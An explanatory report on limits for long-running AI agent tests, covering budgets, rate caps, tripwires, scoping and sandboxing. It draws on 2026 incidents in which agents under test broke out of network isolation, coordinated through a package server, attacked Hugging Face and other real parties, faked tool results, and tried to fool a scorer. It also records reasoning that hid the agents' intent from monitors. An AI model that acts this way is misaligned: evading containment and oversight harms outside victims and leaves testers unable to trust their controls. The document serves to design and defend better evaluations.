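# Budgets, rate caps and tripwires for long-running tests of AI agents

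## What budgets, rate caps and tripwires limit in an agent test run

Budgets, rate caps and tripwires are limits that AI developers and outside testers put on AI agents during tests. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work towards a goal in many steps without a person approving each one. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes agent evaluations as tests of whether a model can use tools in a multi-turn feedback loop to solve complex problems, such as debugging software or finding security holes. Such a test costs money and can take minutes or days. It can also do damage outside the test, as happened several times in the summer of 2026.

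A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. A batch is all the runs that testers launch for one evaluation, many of them at the same time. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers before release, puts the usual workload at thousands of simulations or more across several models, with a turnaround of about 48 to 72 hours. Nobody can read thousands of runs in three days, so software has to enforce most of the limits.

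### One run, step by step

In a capture-the-flag task, a common kind of cybersecurity test, the agent has to find a piece of text, the flag, hidden on a simulated machine. The harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools and records its actions, sends the model the instructions and a list of tools. If the model's reply contains a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, the harness passes the command to the sandbox, an isolated computing environment, which runs it. The harness then adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again for its next action.

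This goes on until the agent submits an answer or something stops it. *ReAct Agent*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), whose open-source testing framework, Inspect, is also used by several other organisations, documents a standard version of the loop. The model finishes by calling a special submit tool. If it stops calling tools without submitting, the harness sends a message urging it to continue or submit. An agent that is stuck and doesn't submit will therefore keep going until the conversation is too long for the model to take in at once. Testers who want long runs remove that limit too, by having the harness condense the older parts of the conversation.

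The harness runs outside the sandbox. According to UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, this is partly for security, since commands enter the sandbox only from outside. It also makes the harness a convenient place to count and refuse actions. But the harness counts a tool call as one action whether it lists a folder or starts a script that sends ten thousand requests. The sandbox also doesn't contain everything a tool does, because the tool's own code runs in the harness and only the work it hands over runs inside the sandbox, as UK AISI's *Sandboxing* explains. A web-search tool therefore still works when the sandbox is cut off from the internet.

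Testers measure the length of a run in tool calls, hours, dollars, turns (one turn is one reply from the model) or tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). Token counts climb quickly because the model rereads the conversation at every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the hundredth turn starts with about 200,000 tokens of input, and the model reads roughly 10 million tokens over the hundred turns.

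Some runs also contain more than one loop, because the model can delegate part of its task to other agents, called sub-agents, which propose actions and get results back in the same way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company enables this feature for a fraction of its runs. In most of its tests, OpenAI intends agents to stay isolated from one another.

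### Why testers run agents for so long, with fewer safeguards

A capability test is meant to measure the most a model can do, and on hard tasks the result depends heavily on how long the model can work. For UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, researchers raised the token allowance in steps to see which tasks models could solve at each level. Models solved about 8% of the institute's narrow cybersecurity tasks only once the allowance reached 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. No model completed one larger simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Earlier work by UK AISI had found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same amount to the success rate. The next few percentage points on a hard task can therefore take as many tokens as all the previous ones together.

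The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires signatories to use test methods that minimise under-elicitation, which is when a test draws out less than the model can do. The Code's examples of suitable measures include adapting the computing allowance and the rate limits, so a signatory can't make its tests safe just by making them short.

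The case for reducing safeguards is similar. Released models usually come with classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests or actions. If a classifier blocks an attack in a test, the testers learn that the classifier works but not whether the model could have carried out the attack. They need to know both, because the model's ability determines how good the classifier has to be. In its July notice about a breach during testing, OpenAI (2026) said it estimates maximal cyber capabilities by running the evaluation without its production classifiers. An August statement from OpenAI (2026) on tests by outside partners adds that such results don't show how models ordinarily behave in public use. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) calls disabled classifiers and open internet access common practice in testing the most advanced models.

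In its July evaluation, OpenAI left off the monitoring it had built for long-running models and its product's standing instructions and harness, as well as the filters. When it later measured how readily a model compromised infrastructure during the same kind of test, it found that the production harness and instructions could cut the rate more than a hundredfold, though neither is a safety filter. Without any of these protections, testers have to rely much more on the limits around the run.

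### A total, a flow and an event

An action budget limits the total a run may use. In Inspect, testers can set a budget for time, messages, turns, tokens or cost, and the examples in UK AISI's *Setting Limits* include 300 turns, 500,000 tokens and two dollars. The reasons it gives for setting limits are that models get stuck on tasks they have no realistic prospect of finishing and that commands sometimes hang. A budget limits only the quantity it counts. Inspect's "working time", for instance, excludes time the run spends waiting, even if processes are still running in the background, so UK AISI advises setting a limit on clock time as well.

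A rate cap limits how much a run or a batch may do per unit of time. It protects shared machines from the kind of sustained, high-volume agent activity that took down an internal service at OpenAI in July 2026. It also gives people time to respond. If a team needs an hour to notice and stop a problem, a run capped at 10 tool calls a minute can make at most 600 more calls in that hour.

A tripwire reacts to an event the testers defined in advance, such as a connection to a forbidden address or the use of a planted password. It may end the run, pause it, or only alert someone.

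A strict budget, rate cap or tripwire is not enough on its own. For example, suppose a run has a budget of 2,000 tool calls, a rate cap of 10 calls a minute, and a tripwire on any connection that leaves the test network.

| What the agent does | Budget | Rate cap | Tripwire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletes a database that other runs are using, on its 12th call | Allows it | Allows it | Silent, because the database is inside the test network |
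| Makes one call every two minutes, day and night | Ends the run after about 67 hours | Allows it | Silent |
| Tries to send 600 calls in one minute to a shared server | Allows it | Holds it to 10 | Silent |
| Opens one connection to an outside website | Allows it | Allows it | Fires |

Nothing in the table stops the deletion. A budget would have to be under 12 calls to prevent it, which would make the test useless. The testers would have had to foresee the risk and either block the run from writing to that database or add a tripwire for deletions.

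Tripwires in general have this weakness. The one in the example would also miss an agent that misused a permitted service inside the network. Longer runs make the problem worse, because harm can build up over many steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports cases in which each step could look acceptable on its own while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. The company responded with a monitor that reviews whole sessions. Broader detection can cause false alarms, however. In cybersecurity tests, Irregular found that existing monitoring tools and most classifiers flag the majority of the actions the agent is supposed to take, because its task is to carry out attacks.

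### When a run reaches a limit

A hard limit ends the run, while a soft limit triggers a warning, slows the run, or pauses it until someone decides whether to continue. Inspect's per-run limits are hard. When a run reaches one, it exits early and the harness scores whatever answer exists at that point. UK AISI observes that this score is nearly always "incorrect". OpenAI's monitor for long-running sessions works as a soft limit. It pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

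A limit can be hard for a sub-agent but little more than a notice for the run as a whole. When a model calls a sub-agent as a tool in Inspect and the sub-agent hits its limit, the harness sends the calling model a notice and the run continues. A tester who wants to bound the whole run therefore also needs a limit on the run itself.

Soft limits seem to suit long tasks better, since a person can review the record and grant a promising run a further allowance, known as a renewal. If 2% of a 3,000-run batch reaches a soft limit and each decision takes ten minutes, someone has to spend ten hours making 60 decisions, possibly starting in the middle of the night. If a soft limit only warns and nobody is there to read the warning, the run continues. Pausing the run by default is safer, but it leaves machines idle and delays the result.

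### One run and the whole batch

Per-run limits give little control over a batch. If 3,000 runs each have a budget of 2,000 tool calls, the batch can make six million calls without any run exceeding its budget. If 200 runs go at once, each capped at 10 calls a minute, a server they share may receive 2,000 calls a minute. Limiting the batch requires separate caps on the combined total and the combined rate.

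Inspect lets testers cap how many runs and sandboxes are active at the same time. UK AISI gives practical reasons for doing so, such as keeping the machines stable and not losing too many results if a batch is interrupted. The cap slows the batch as a side effect, but it doesn't limit the total, because a new run starts whenever an old one finishes.

A tester who considers only the risk of a single run can also underestimate the risk across a large batch. Irregular says its own incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. If the rate were 1 in 10,000 and runs were independent, a batch of 5,000 would have about a 39% chance of containing at least one incident.

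Separate runs may also not be independent. In the July incident, agents in separate runs found ways to communicate and pooled their work, which OpenAI says amplified their capabilities well beyond what any one agent might have achieved alone. A budget for each run is a poor guide to what such a group can do. A serious tripwire in one run should therefore probably pause related runs too, at least until someone has checked whether they are connected.

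### The tests that need the most room

Limits are hard to set because tests need different amounts of freedom, and those that need the most are often the ones in which a mistake would do the most harm. An agent that edits a spreadsheet needs a few dozen calls and no internet, and the worst likely outcome is a ruined file in a disposable sandbox. An agent that attacks a simulated company network may need tens of millions of tokens and a way to download tools, and it works with its filters off, under instructions to break into systems.

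Irregular's incidents usually came late, often hundreds of turns into a run. A limit of 100 turns would probably have prevented most of them, but it would also have cut off many of the long, multi-stage attempts that the evaluation existed to measure. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible, and that some turned to riskier strategies as they used more reasoning effort. Persistence can help an agent solve a hard problem, but it also gives the agent more chances to try something it shouldn't.

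The conflict is sharper for some limits than for others. Length is hard to cut, because an agent can't complete a task that takes 30 million tokens with only 3 million. Internet access may be easier to restrict. Irregular argues that controlled access is at times critical for realism, since real attackers use the internet, and that seems right for some scenarios. But UK AISI had opened the internet to its agents mainly so that they could download tools, which requires far less than the whole internet. It is now building finer network controls for these tests and expects teams to justify open access.

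## Test runs that went out of bounds in 2026

Between April and July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI reached real people and organisations outside the tests. The cyber filters were off in all three cases. OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep their agents off the internet, while UK AISI had deliberately given its agents access.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The runs used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must build a working attack on it. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could all reach an internal server from which agents installed software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training runs began leaving each other notes on that server on 12 May, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both around that time.

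On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator rights on the package server. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. The staff on call traced it to the evaluation and found that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. They advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for the decision, but because this was a hacking test, staff may have taken the alert as a sign that it was working as intended.

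The agents continued for another week, and late on 4 July their traffic took the server down. Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found the administrator-level break-in, took the server offline, and had a rebuilt one running early the next day. The on-call staff had found the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it or how much it mattered. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

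An agent was on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, and by that afternoon there was a new message board. OpenAI had repaired the server, but the research model it was testing had done part of its training while the first message board was up.

The best figures for what followed come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For it, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the main message board. These 1,200 posted more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the agents involved ran the internal research model,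 and the rest ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are estimates. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and left most of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to one worker to administrator-level access in less than 13 hours.

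Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, The Decoder reports. That averages about five a minute for the whole group, or 25 in total per agent if 700 took part, so a cap of 10 calls a minute on each run would probably never have triggered. Volume was high on the package server, where METR found about 20 million entries in the part that held the message board. About 1.2 million of these belonged to messages and files, and fewer than 5% of the rest looked like the result of ordinary package installation.

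The runs also had budgets of some kind, but these did not work as a safeguard. METR describes agents recruiting others for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks. The recruits had little budget left, so they had less to lose. Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the runs ended at the same time, including those of the attack's main coordinators, and activity fell sharply. METR could not find out why.

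Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. It did not yet know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the runs came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, more than eight days after the intrusion began, and concerned a new break-in on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets, such as access keys, from a cloud store. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July.

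### Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found three incidents, all in tests involving Irregular. They came from six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that the earliest took place in April.

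According to Anthropic's later assessment, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. maxrave.dev's *Anthropic says Claude reached real systems during three cybersecurity evaluation incidents* reports that in the worst case a model got into a company's database holding several hundred rows of production data. It also reports that in another case a model published a malicious software package in a public registry, and that 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and told the affected organisations on 27 July.

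The earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months and came to light only because another company had made an announcement. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 of them at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. In September, Anthropic extended the search to 481 million transcripts. That brought the count to four incidents, all in evaluations from the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

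### UK AISI

From 25 to 28 July, AI agents that UK AISI was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one. It tested seven models in 122 runs and found 19 such actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

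The share of affected runs, 8%, is roughly 1,900 times the share in Anthropic's first review. Much of that difference is probably because every UK AISI run had a hard task and an open connection, while Anthropic's total includes any run that could have obtained access, even if the agent never had a reason to look for it. A team that plans to give its agents open internet access should plan for a rate closer to UK AISI's.

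The longest campaign lasted 34.5 hours, according to Willison's account of a timeline in the institute's technical report. An agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the test, and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer. While the agent was still working, a member of the public warned that the code was malware. *Deviant Machines* (2026) points out that a maintainer prevented harm by refusing the code, as did an outsider by opening it only in an isolated environment.

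UK AISI noticed the behaviour on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The evaluation team began reviewing the run within minutes, and within an hour of the alert the institute had terminated every run and isolated the machines. It says monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

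These runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

In all these cases, the testers took far longer to notice the problem than to respond to it. OpenAI took eight days to notice and another five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. UK AISI took up to three days to notice and then an hour to respond. A faster stop would have helped a little at OpenAI, but before anyone noticed the problem, only automatic limits could have made a difference.

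### Operational failure or misaligned behaviour

One reading of these events is that the testers made mistakes and the agents behaved as expected. UK AISI partly accepts this. It writes that its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree, that it had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and that in some runs a prompt wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed. Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", given that the filters were off and the network was unrestricted. The Next Web treats Anthropic's incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain, since they all came through one partner. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by CyberScoop that many factors had contributed and that it was following a "blameless postmortem culture".

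This reading fits Anthropic's case best, because the testers told the model something false. If a model attacks a company's website after its testers have said that everything it can reach is simulated, it is at least partly following its instructions.

It fits OpenAI's case much less well. The ExploitGym instructions allowed only the intended way of attacking the target. METR found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and joined anyway, partly because they were inclined to help other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. OpenAI calls this "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" and blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents.

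The two investigations differ on what the agents wanted. OpenAI says they were looking for the solutions. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could fool it into accepting answers they had obtained improperly. The agents believed the scorer would review how they got their answers, but OpenAI had never implemented such a review.

METR and OpenAI also describe the state of the records differently, which matters for any budget or tripwire that depends on those records. METR found faked tool results in about 7% of the transcripts, all apparently small experiments. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see.

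OpenAI traces some of the behaviour to training. Its models had sometimes been rewarded for getting round their environment, and in one training run that contributed to the research model, the rate of such probing rose over time. If that is right, an operational failure months before the evaluation began partly caused the misalignment.

In August, UK AISI could not say whether its agent had understood that it was dealing with real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, November 2026) reports experiments on this question. They resumed the worst run at the point where the agent was about to submit its malicious code. The model continued from a summary of its earlier work, and a simulator with no internet access supplied the tool results.

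The original summary had used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people, so a mistake from early in the run carried over into everything after it. The researchers replaced these words with neutral terms, then added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would do harm. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 trials. When the researchers also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25.

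The last result supports both readings. An explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks, so the missing instruction at UK AISI probably mattered. But a well-aligned model should not have needed one after 16 reminders that the victim was real, and in 12% of the trials the model attacked despite the prohibition. The trials began at the worst moment of the worst run, so the 12% rate doesn't predict how often a prohibition would fail in ordinary tests.

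Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning". The bad arguments they catalogued all led to the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. For instance, the model sometimes took the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial. Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic concluded that its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the Irregular incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

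The researchers also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios with a similar temptation. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or less. Such large differences between models in the same test set-up suggest that the set-up was not the only cause.

The low scores are less reassuring than they look, because the newer Anthropic models often suspected that they were in an alignment test and may have held back for that reason. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its attempts that its tool results were made up, which makes its result hard to interpret too. Staff of the institute whose test went wrong wrote the study, so it isn't independent. METR is to review the incident separately.

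When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, they usually cited a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account. Other models mostly said that the attack was harmful or out of scope. Practical obstacles were therefore much of what stopped the first three models, which is a good reason to build more obstacles into the test.

The operational errors explain why the agents could reach outsiders and why nobody noticed for so long, but not why over 90% of a large group joined an attack they recognised as out of scope, or why one model kept attacking someone it could identify as real. Correcting the network settings would be enough if configuration were the only problem. If models also look for ways round a boundary, the limits have to hold against an agent that is trying to get past them, and testers have to check them again for each new model. Järviniemi and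 colleagues, who make the case for misalignment, also consider hardened test environments essential.

### Which limits failed

OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Stopping the run on 27 June would have ended the first break-in about a week sooner and probably avoided the outage. But it might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face unless OpenAI had also investigated the message board and tested the repaired server against the same model before resuming. When OpenAI interrupted the evaluations on 5 July, its agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

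Anthropic's case would have been the easiest to catch automatically. Any outside connection from a network that is supposed to be sealed is a fault, so an alarm triggered by the first one would rarely be false. The same alarm would have been useless at UK AISI, where agents were allowed to go online.

The last column of the table is inferred, since nobody has rerun these tests with different limits. Some entries under "Missing" are inferred too, because the organisations describe their network controls in more detail than their budgets and rate caps.

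| Case | Missing | Present but ignored | Present but ineffective | What might have acted earlier (inference) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | A tight enough cap on the combined traffic of all runs to the package server | The alert of 27 June, which staff investigated without stopping the run | Network isolation, which agents got past again after the repair; budgets for single runs | A combined cap on the package server, before the outage of 4 July; a rule to pause the whole batch after a confirmed break-in and restart only once the repair has held in a trial |
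| Anthropic and Irregular | An alarm on outgoing connections; an effective check before launch that the network was closed | None reported | Network isolation, because of the configuration error | Either of the two missing limits, possibly as early as April |
| UK AISI | A restriction on where agents could connect; monitoring built for the evaluation | None reported | General traffic monitoring, which raised the alarm up to three days after the behaviour began | An allowlist (a list of permitted destinations) covering only the tools the task required; a pause for review after 12 hours, which would have interrupted the longest campaign with about 22 hours still to go |

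## Deciding what a run may do before it starts

When OpenAI's on-call staff looked into the alert of 27 June, they had to judge whether the agents' scanning of the research network was part of their test. A written scope would probably have settled the question. In this short document, the team states before launch what an evaluation's runs may do and who is responsible for them. Network rules, budgets and tripwires all follow from it, because each depends on knowing what is normal for the test and what is forbidden.

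### What goes into the scope

The scope should list permitted targets by exact address as well as by name. In one of the Irregular incidents described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the fictional target shared its name with a real website, which made it harder to tell what was part of the exercise. Someone should check that no company or domain invented for a task has the same name as a real one.

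The list of actions should include prohibitions that seem too obvious to mention. UK AISI says it left out a ban on social engineering (manipulating people into helping with an attack) because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed one.

The team records in the scope what network access the task needs and why, including any tools that run on the model provider's servers, such as web search. METR's *Isolation Levels*, part of the documentation for its evaluation platform, recommends treating such a tool as a grant of network access, because the sandbox's network rules don't apply to it. The scope also gives the run's expected length, so that whoever is on call knows whether a run in its twentieth hour is unusual.

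The team should write down a reason for each safeguard it switches off. Measuring a model's maximum ability is a good reason to turn off a filter that blocks attacks, but a much weaker reason to turn off a monitor that only raises an alarm.

The scope then names an owner and the people who may stop the runs. OpenAI plans to clarify who may pause or end affected activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. Staff who are paged about a severe alert can already end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June the default was to let the runs continue, and they did.

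An approval should also expire. UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. If an approval covers only one model version, someone has to review the risk again when the model changes.

The system monitoring a run needs the scope as much as the staff do. Anthropic asks outside testers to give the monitor the scope and to end any run that violates the scope. Without it, a monitor can't easily distinguish an attack on the practice target from an attack on something else. That is probably part of why ordinary monitoring tools flag so much of what agents do in cybersecurity tests.

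### Sorting evaluations by risk

A team with dozens of evaluations can't debate each one from scratch, so it helps to sort them into levels, each with minimum protections. A task's subject doesn't reliably show which level it belongs in. On 8 May, seven weeks before agents took over OpenAI's package server, an agent in a training run tried to compromise the same server while working on a spreadsheet. The task referred to files on Google Drive, which the agent could not reach, and the package server was one of the few tools it had.

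The limits on a run should depend on the model's capability, which safeguards are off and how much access the task needs. Anthropic has observed that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody had thought to write down. In March 2026, UK AISI reported that advanced models could reliably escape from sandboxes with common configuration mistakes when testers prompted them to. A sandbox that was good enough for last year's model may therefore not contain a new one.

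UK AISI's sandboxing guidance divides isolation into three axes. Tooling covers which tools the model has and whether it can execute code. Host isolation keeps the model from escaping to, or damaging, the machine underneath, and network isolation controls what it can reach over the network. UK AISI intends the guidance to help the senior person responsible and the technical lead decide case by case, and it offers virtual machines, which imitate a whole computer, for high-risk evaluations. UK AISI's Engineering Playbook, a 2026 guide to building such testing infrastructure, also follows the principle of matching containment to the risk of the work.

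Teams should rate the three axes separately, because strength on one doesn't make up for weakness on another. In July, UK AISI's agents ran in virtual machines, but the network was open, so they had no need to break out, and none tried.

METR's platform has two levels, strict and standard. At the strict level, the people who launch the evaluation decide what its sandboxes can reach. If they allow no network access and a task requires it, the platform refuses the task at the start. If they list certain addresses, their list replaces the task's own. The platform gives no error for addresses they left out, so an omission shows up only as failed connections during the run. At the standard level, each task's own settings determine its network access. This matters when a team borrows tasks, because whoever wrote them may have opened the whole internet for convenience. A team can raise the level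 for a single task but can't lower it below the level of the whole evaluation.

The scheme below is an illustration, not any organisation's official one. The highest entry in any column decides the level.

| Level | Model | Safeguards | Access the task needs | Minimum conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Released, with a clean record in runs of this length | All on | Nothing outside the sandbox | Ordinary sandbox with no network; the owner approves |
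| Medium | Released, but new to runs of this length | Filters on, production instructions or harness changed | Software packages | Hardened sandbox; the technical lead approves as well |
| High | Unreleased, or able to find and exploit security holes | Filters off | Shared internal services or the internet | Virtual machine and live monitoring; a senior manager approves as well |

Under this rule, nearly every test of an unreleased model is high-risk, even a spreadsheet task. The incident of 8 May suggests that this caution is not excessive. The added burden is often small, since METR says that most tasks run unchanged at its strict level.

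Some tasks do slow down, however. In one of METR's hardened settings, the system records every program start before letting it proceed. A loop that starts one program after another reached about 35 starts a second there, compared with about 410 in a more open setting, though 64 such loops running at once lost no speed. When a test has a time limit, a slow sandbox can make a model look weaker than it is, so the team should measure the slowdown before setting the limit.

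### Checking that the tasks can be solved

An agent with an impossible task will run out of legitimate things to try, and OpenAI's agents rarely gave up. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

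The main message board began with such a task. The agent that started the board had concluded that it could not get the flag through the intended weakness, because the program discarded the output it needed. In its first message, the agent asked other agents for ideas.

Some of OpenAI's 198 unsolved tasks may be possible but very hard. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's developers that about 30–40% of the targets are impossible to exploit with the intended vulnerability. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, well above 198. If the estimate is right, models have produced correct answers for at least 70 tasks that nobody can solve as intended. This could have happened, since OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent obtained its flag. The estimate may also be too high.

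Testers can easily include impossible tasks by accident. *ExploitGym* (2026) describes a benchmark of tasks based on real vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the browser engine V8 and ordinary programs. METR points out that it can be hard to tell whether a vulnerability allows a working attack.

Limits can also make a solvable task impossible. The spreadsheet task of 8 May would have been routine with access to Google Drive. The first note that agents left for each other on the package server in May came from a similar task, in which an agent could not reach a protein database file and asked others to upload it.

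The team should check each task in its final form by running a known solution in the same sandbox and under the same network rules as the agent. Anthropic asks outside testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle. It warns that agents also look for other routes when a target is offline, so the team needs to keep checking that the targets are up throughout the batch.

Tasks with no known solution are harder to handle. Dropping them is safest, but it could hide a stronger model's progress. If testers removed all 198 unsolved tasks from ExploitGym, a model that could solve 700 tasks might get the same perfect score as one that could solve 850. A reasonable compromise is to run the unsolved tasks as a small separate batch with tighter limits, and to accept "I found no permitted solution" as an answer. By default, Inspect's standard loop instead prompts an agent to continue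 if it stops working on a task.

Anthropic's experience with training tasks gives some idea of the work involved. In April it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems ranging from broken tasks to rewards that a model could obtain by cheating. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated checks as false alarms and left flawed environments in use.

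Solvable tasks reduce the risk that an agent goes out of scope, but don't remove it. In some of the UK AISI runs, the agent went out of scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

### Wording the boundaries

Anthropic advises testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if a configuration error makes the claim false.

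This happened in the Irregular tests, and Anthropic thinks the false claim may have led the models to question whether the systems they saw were real. An agent that has only been told not to use a connection doesn't face this problem, because the instruction still applies if it finds one that works.

Agents can also learn a lot about where they are running. In an experiment by UK AISI, an agent with tightly restricted network access identified the institute by name, inferred the operator's full name and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research activity. If the prompt describes the environment falsely, an agent that explores this way may soon find out, and it may then discount the prompt's other statements.

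Good instructions seem to make a large difference, at least together with a good harness. In a preliminary result, OpenAI measured over a hundred times fewer attacks on infrastructure with its production harness and system prompt (standing instructions) than with the lighter, generic prompts it uses to evaluate research models. OpenAI attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in another. It changed the prompt and the harness together, so the result doesn't show how much the wording contributed.

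Even if the wording caused the whole effect, a prompt could not serve as the boundary. One percent of the roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board would still be 12 agents, and one agent was enough to start the board.

The July agents often knew they were going beyond what the ExploitGym prompt allowed and carried on. METR quotes one agent's reasoning: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Other text an agent reads during a run can also influence what it does. Agents received assignments from other agents on the message board, and METR thinks they may have taken these for instructions.

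UK AISI concluded that good containment should work even if the model tests its boundaries. Instructions in the prompt can make violations less frequent, but the network rules must still block violations when an agent doesn't follow those instructions.

### A one-page scope for 1,000 runs

Suppose a team wants to measure how well an unreleased model can attack software. It has 200 tasks, each built around a program with a known weakness, and it allows five attempts at each, for a total of 1,000 runs. It runs 100 at a time and lets each run last up to 24 hours. The agents need to install software packages but don't need the open internet.

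If every run used its full 24 hours, the batch would take ten days, including at least one weekend, and 24,000 hours of agent time. If 22% of the tasks had no permitted solution, the agents could spend up to 5,280 of those hours, in 220 runs, on those tasks. The team therefore checks all 200 tasks before it writes the scope.

| Entry | What the team writes |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | To measure whether this version of the model can build working attacks on programs with known weaknesses |
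| Size and expected length | 200 tasks, five attempts each: 1,000 runs, 100 at a time; up to 24 hours per run and ten days for the batch |
| Permitted targets | The target program for the run's own task, at the address in the prompt |
| Permitted actions | Studying the target, writing and testing attacks on it, installing packages |
| Forbidden actions | Contacting people or other runs; touching any other system; using passwords or keys that belong to anyone else; altering the package service, the harness or the scorer |
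| Network needs | Software packages from approved sources; no open internet and no web search through the model provider |
| Safeguards off | Cyber filters, because they would hide the result; all monitoring stays on |
| Risk level | High, because the model is unreleased and its filters are off |
| Solvability | A known solution has worked for every task in the final sandbox, under the final network rules |
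| Owner | The evaluation lead, by name, with a named deputy for nights and weekends |
| Who may stop it | The owner, the deputy or anyone on call for security, each acting alone; a restart needs both the owner and the head of security |
| Expiry | At the end of the batch, or as soon as the model, tools or network rules change |

The agents get a shorter version, with every boundary as an instruction:

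> Attack only the program at the address below. You may install packages from the approved sources, but you should not use those sources for anything else or connect to any other system. You should not contact people or other agents, or use anyone else's credentials. If you find no permitted way to solve the task, or find that you can reach something outside these limits, stop and report it.

The last sentence works only if the harness accepts such a report as a valid way to finish, so the team has to change any setting that would prompt the agent to keep going.

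METR recommends launching one small run and checking what its sandbox is allowed to reach before scaling up. If this differs from the network access listed in the scope, the team can hold back the remaining runs. Anthropic asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation, even if it was correct the last time.

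## Limiting where a run can connect

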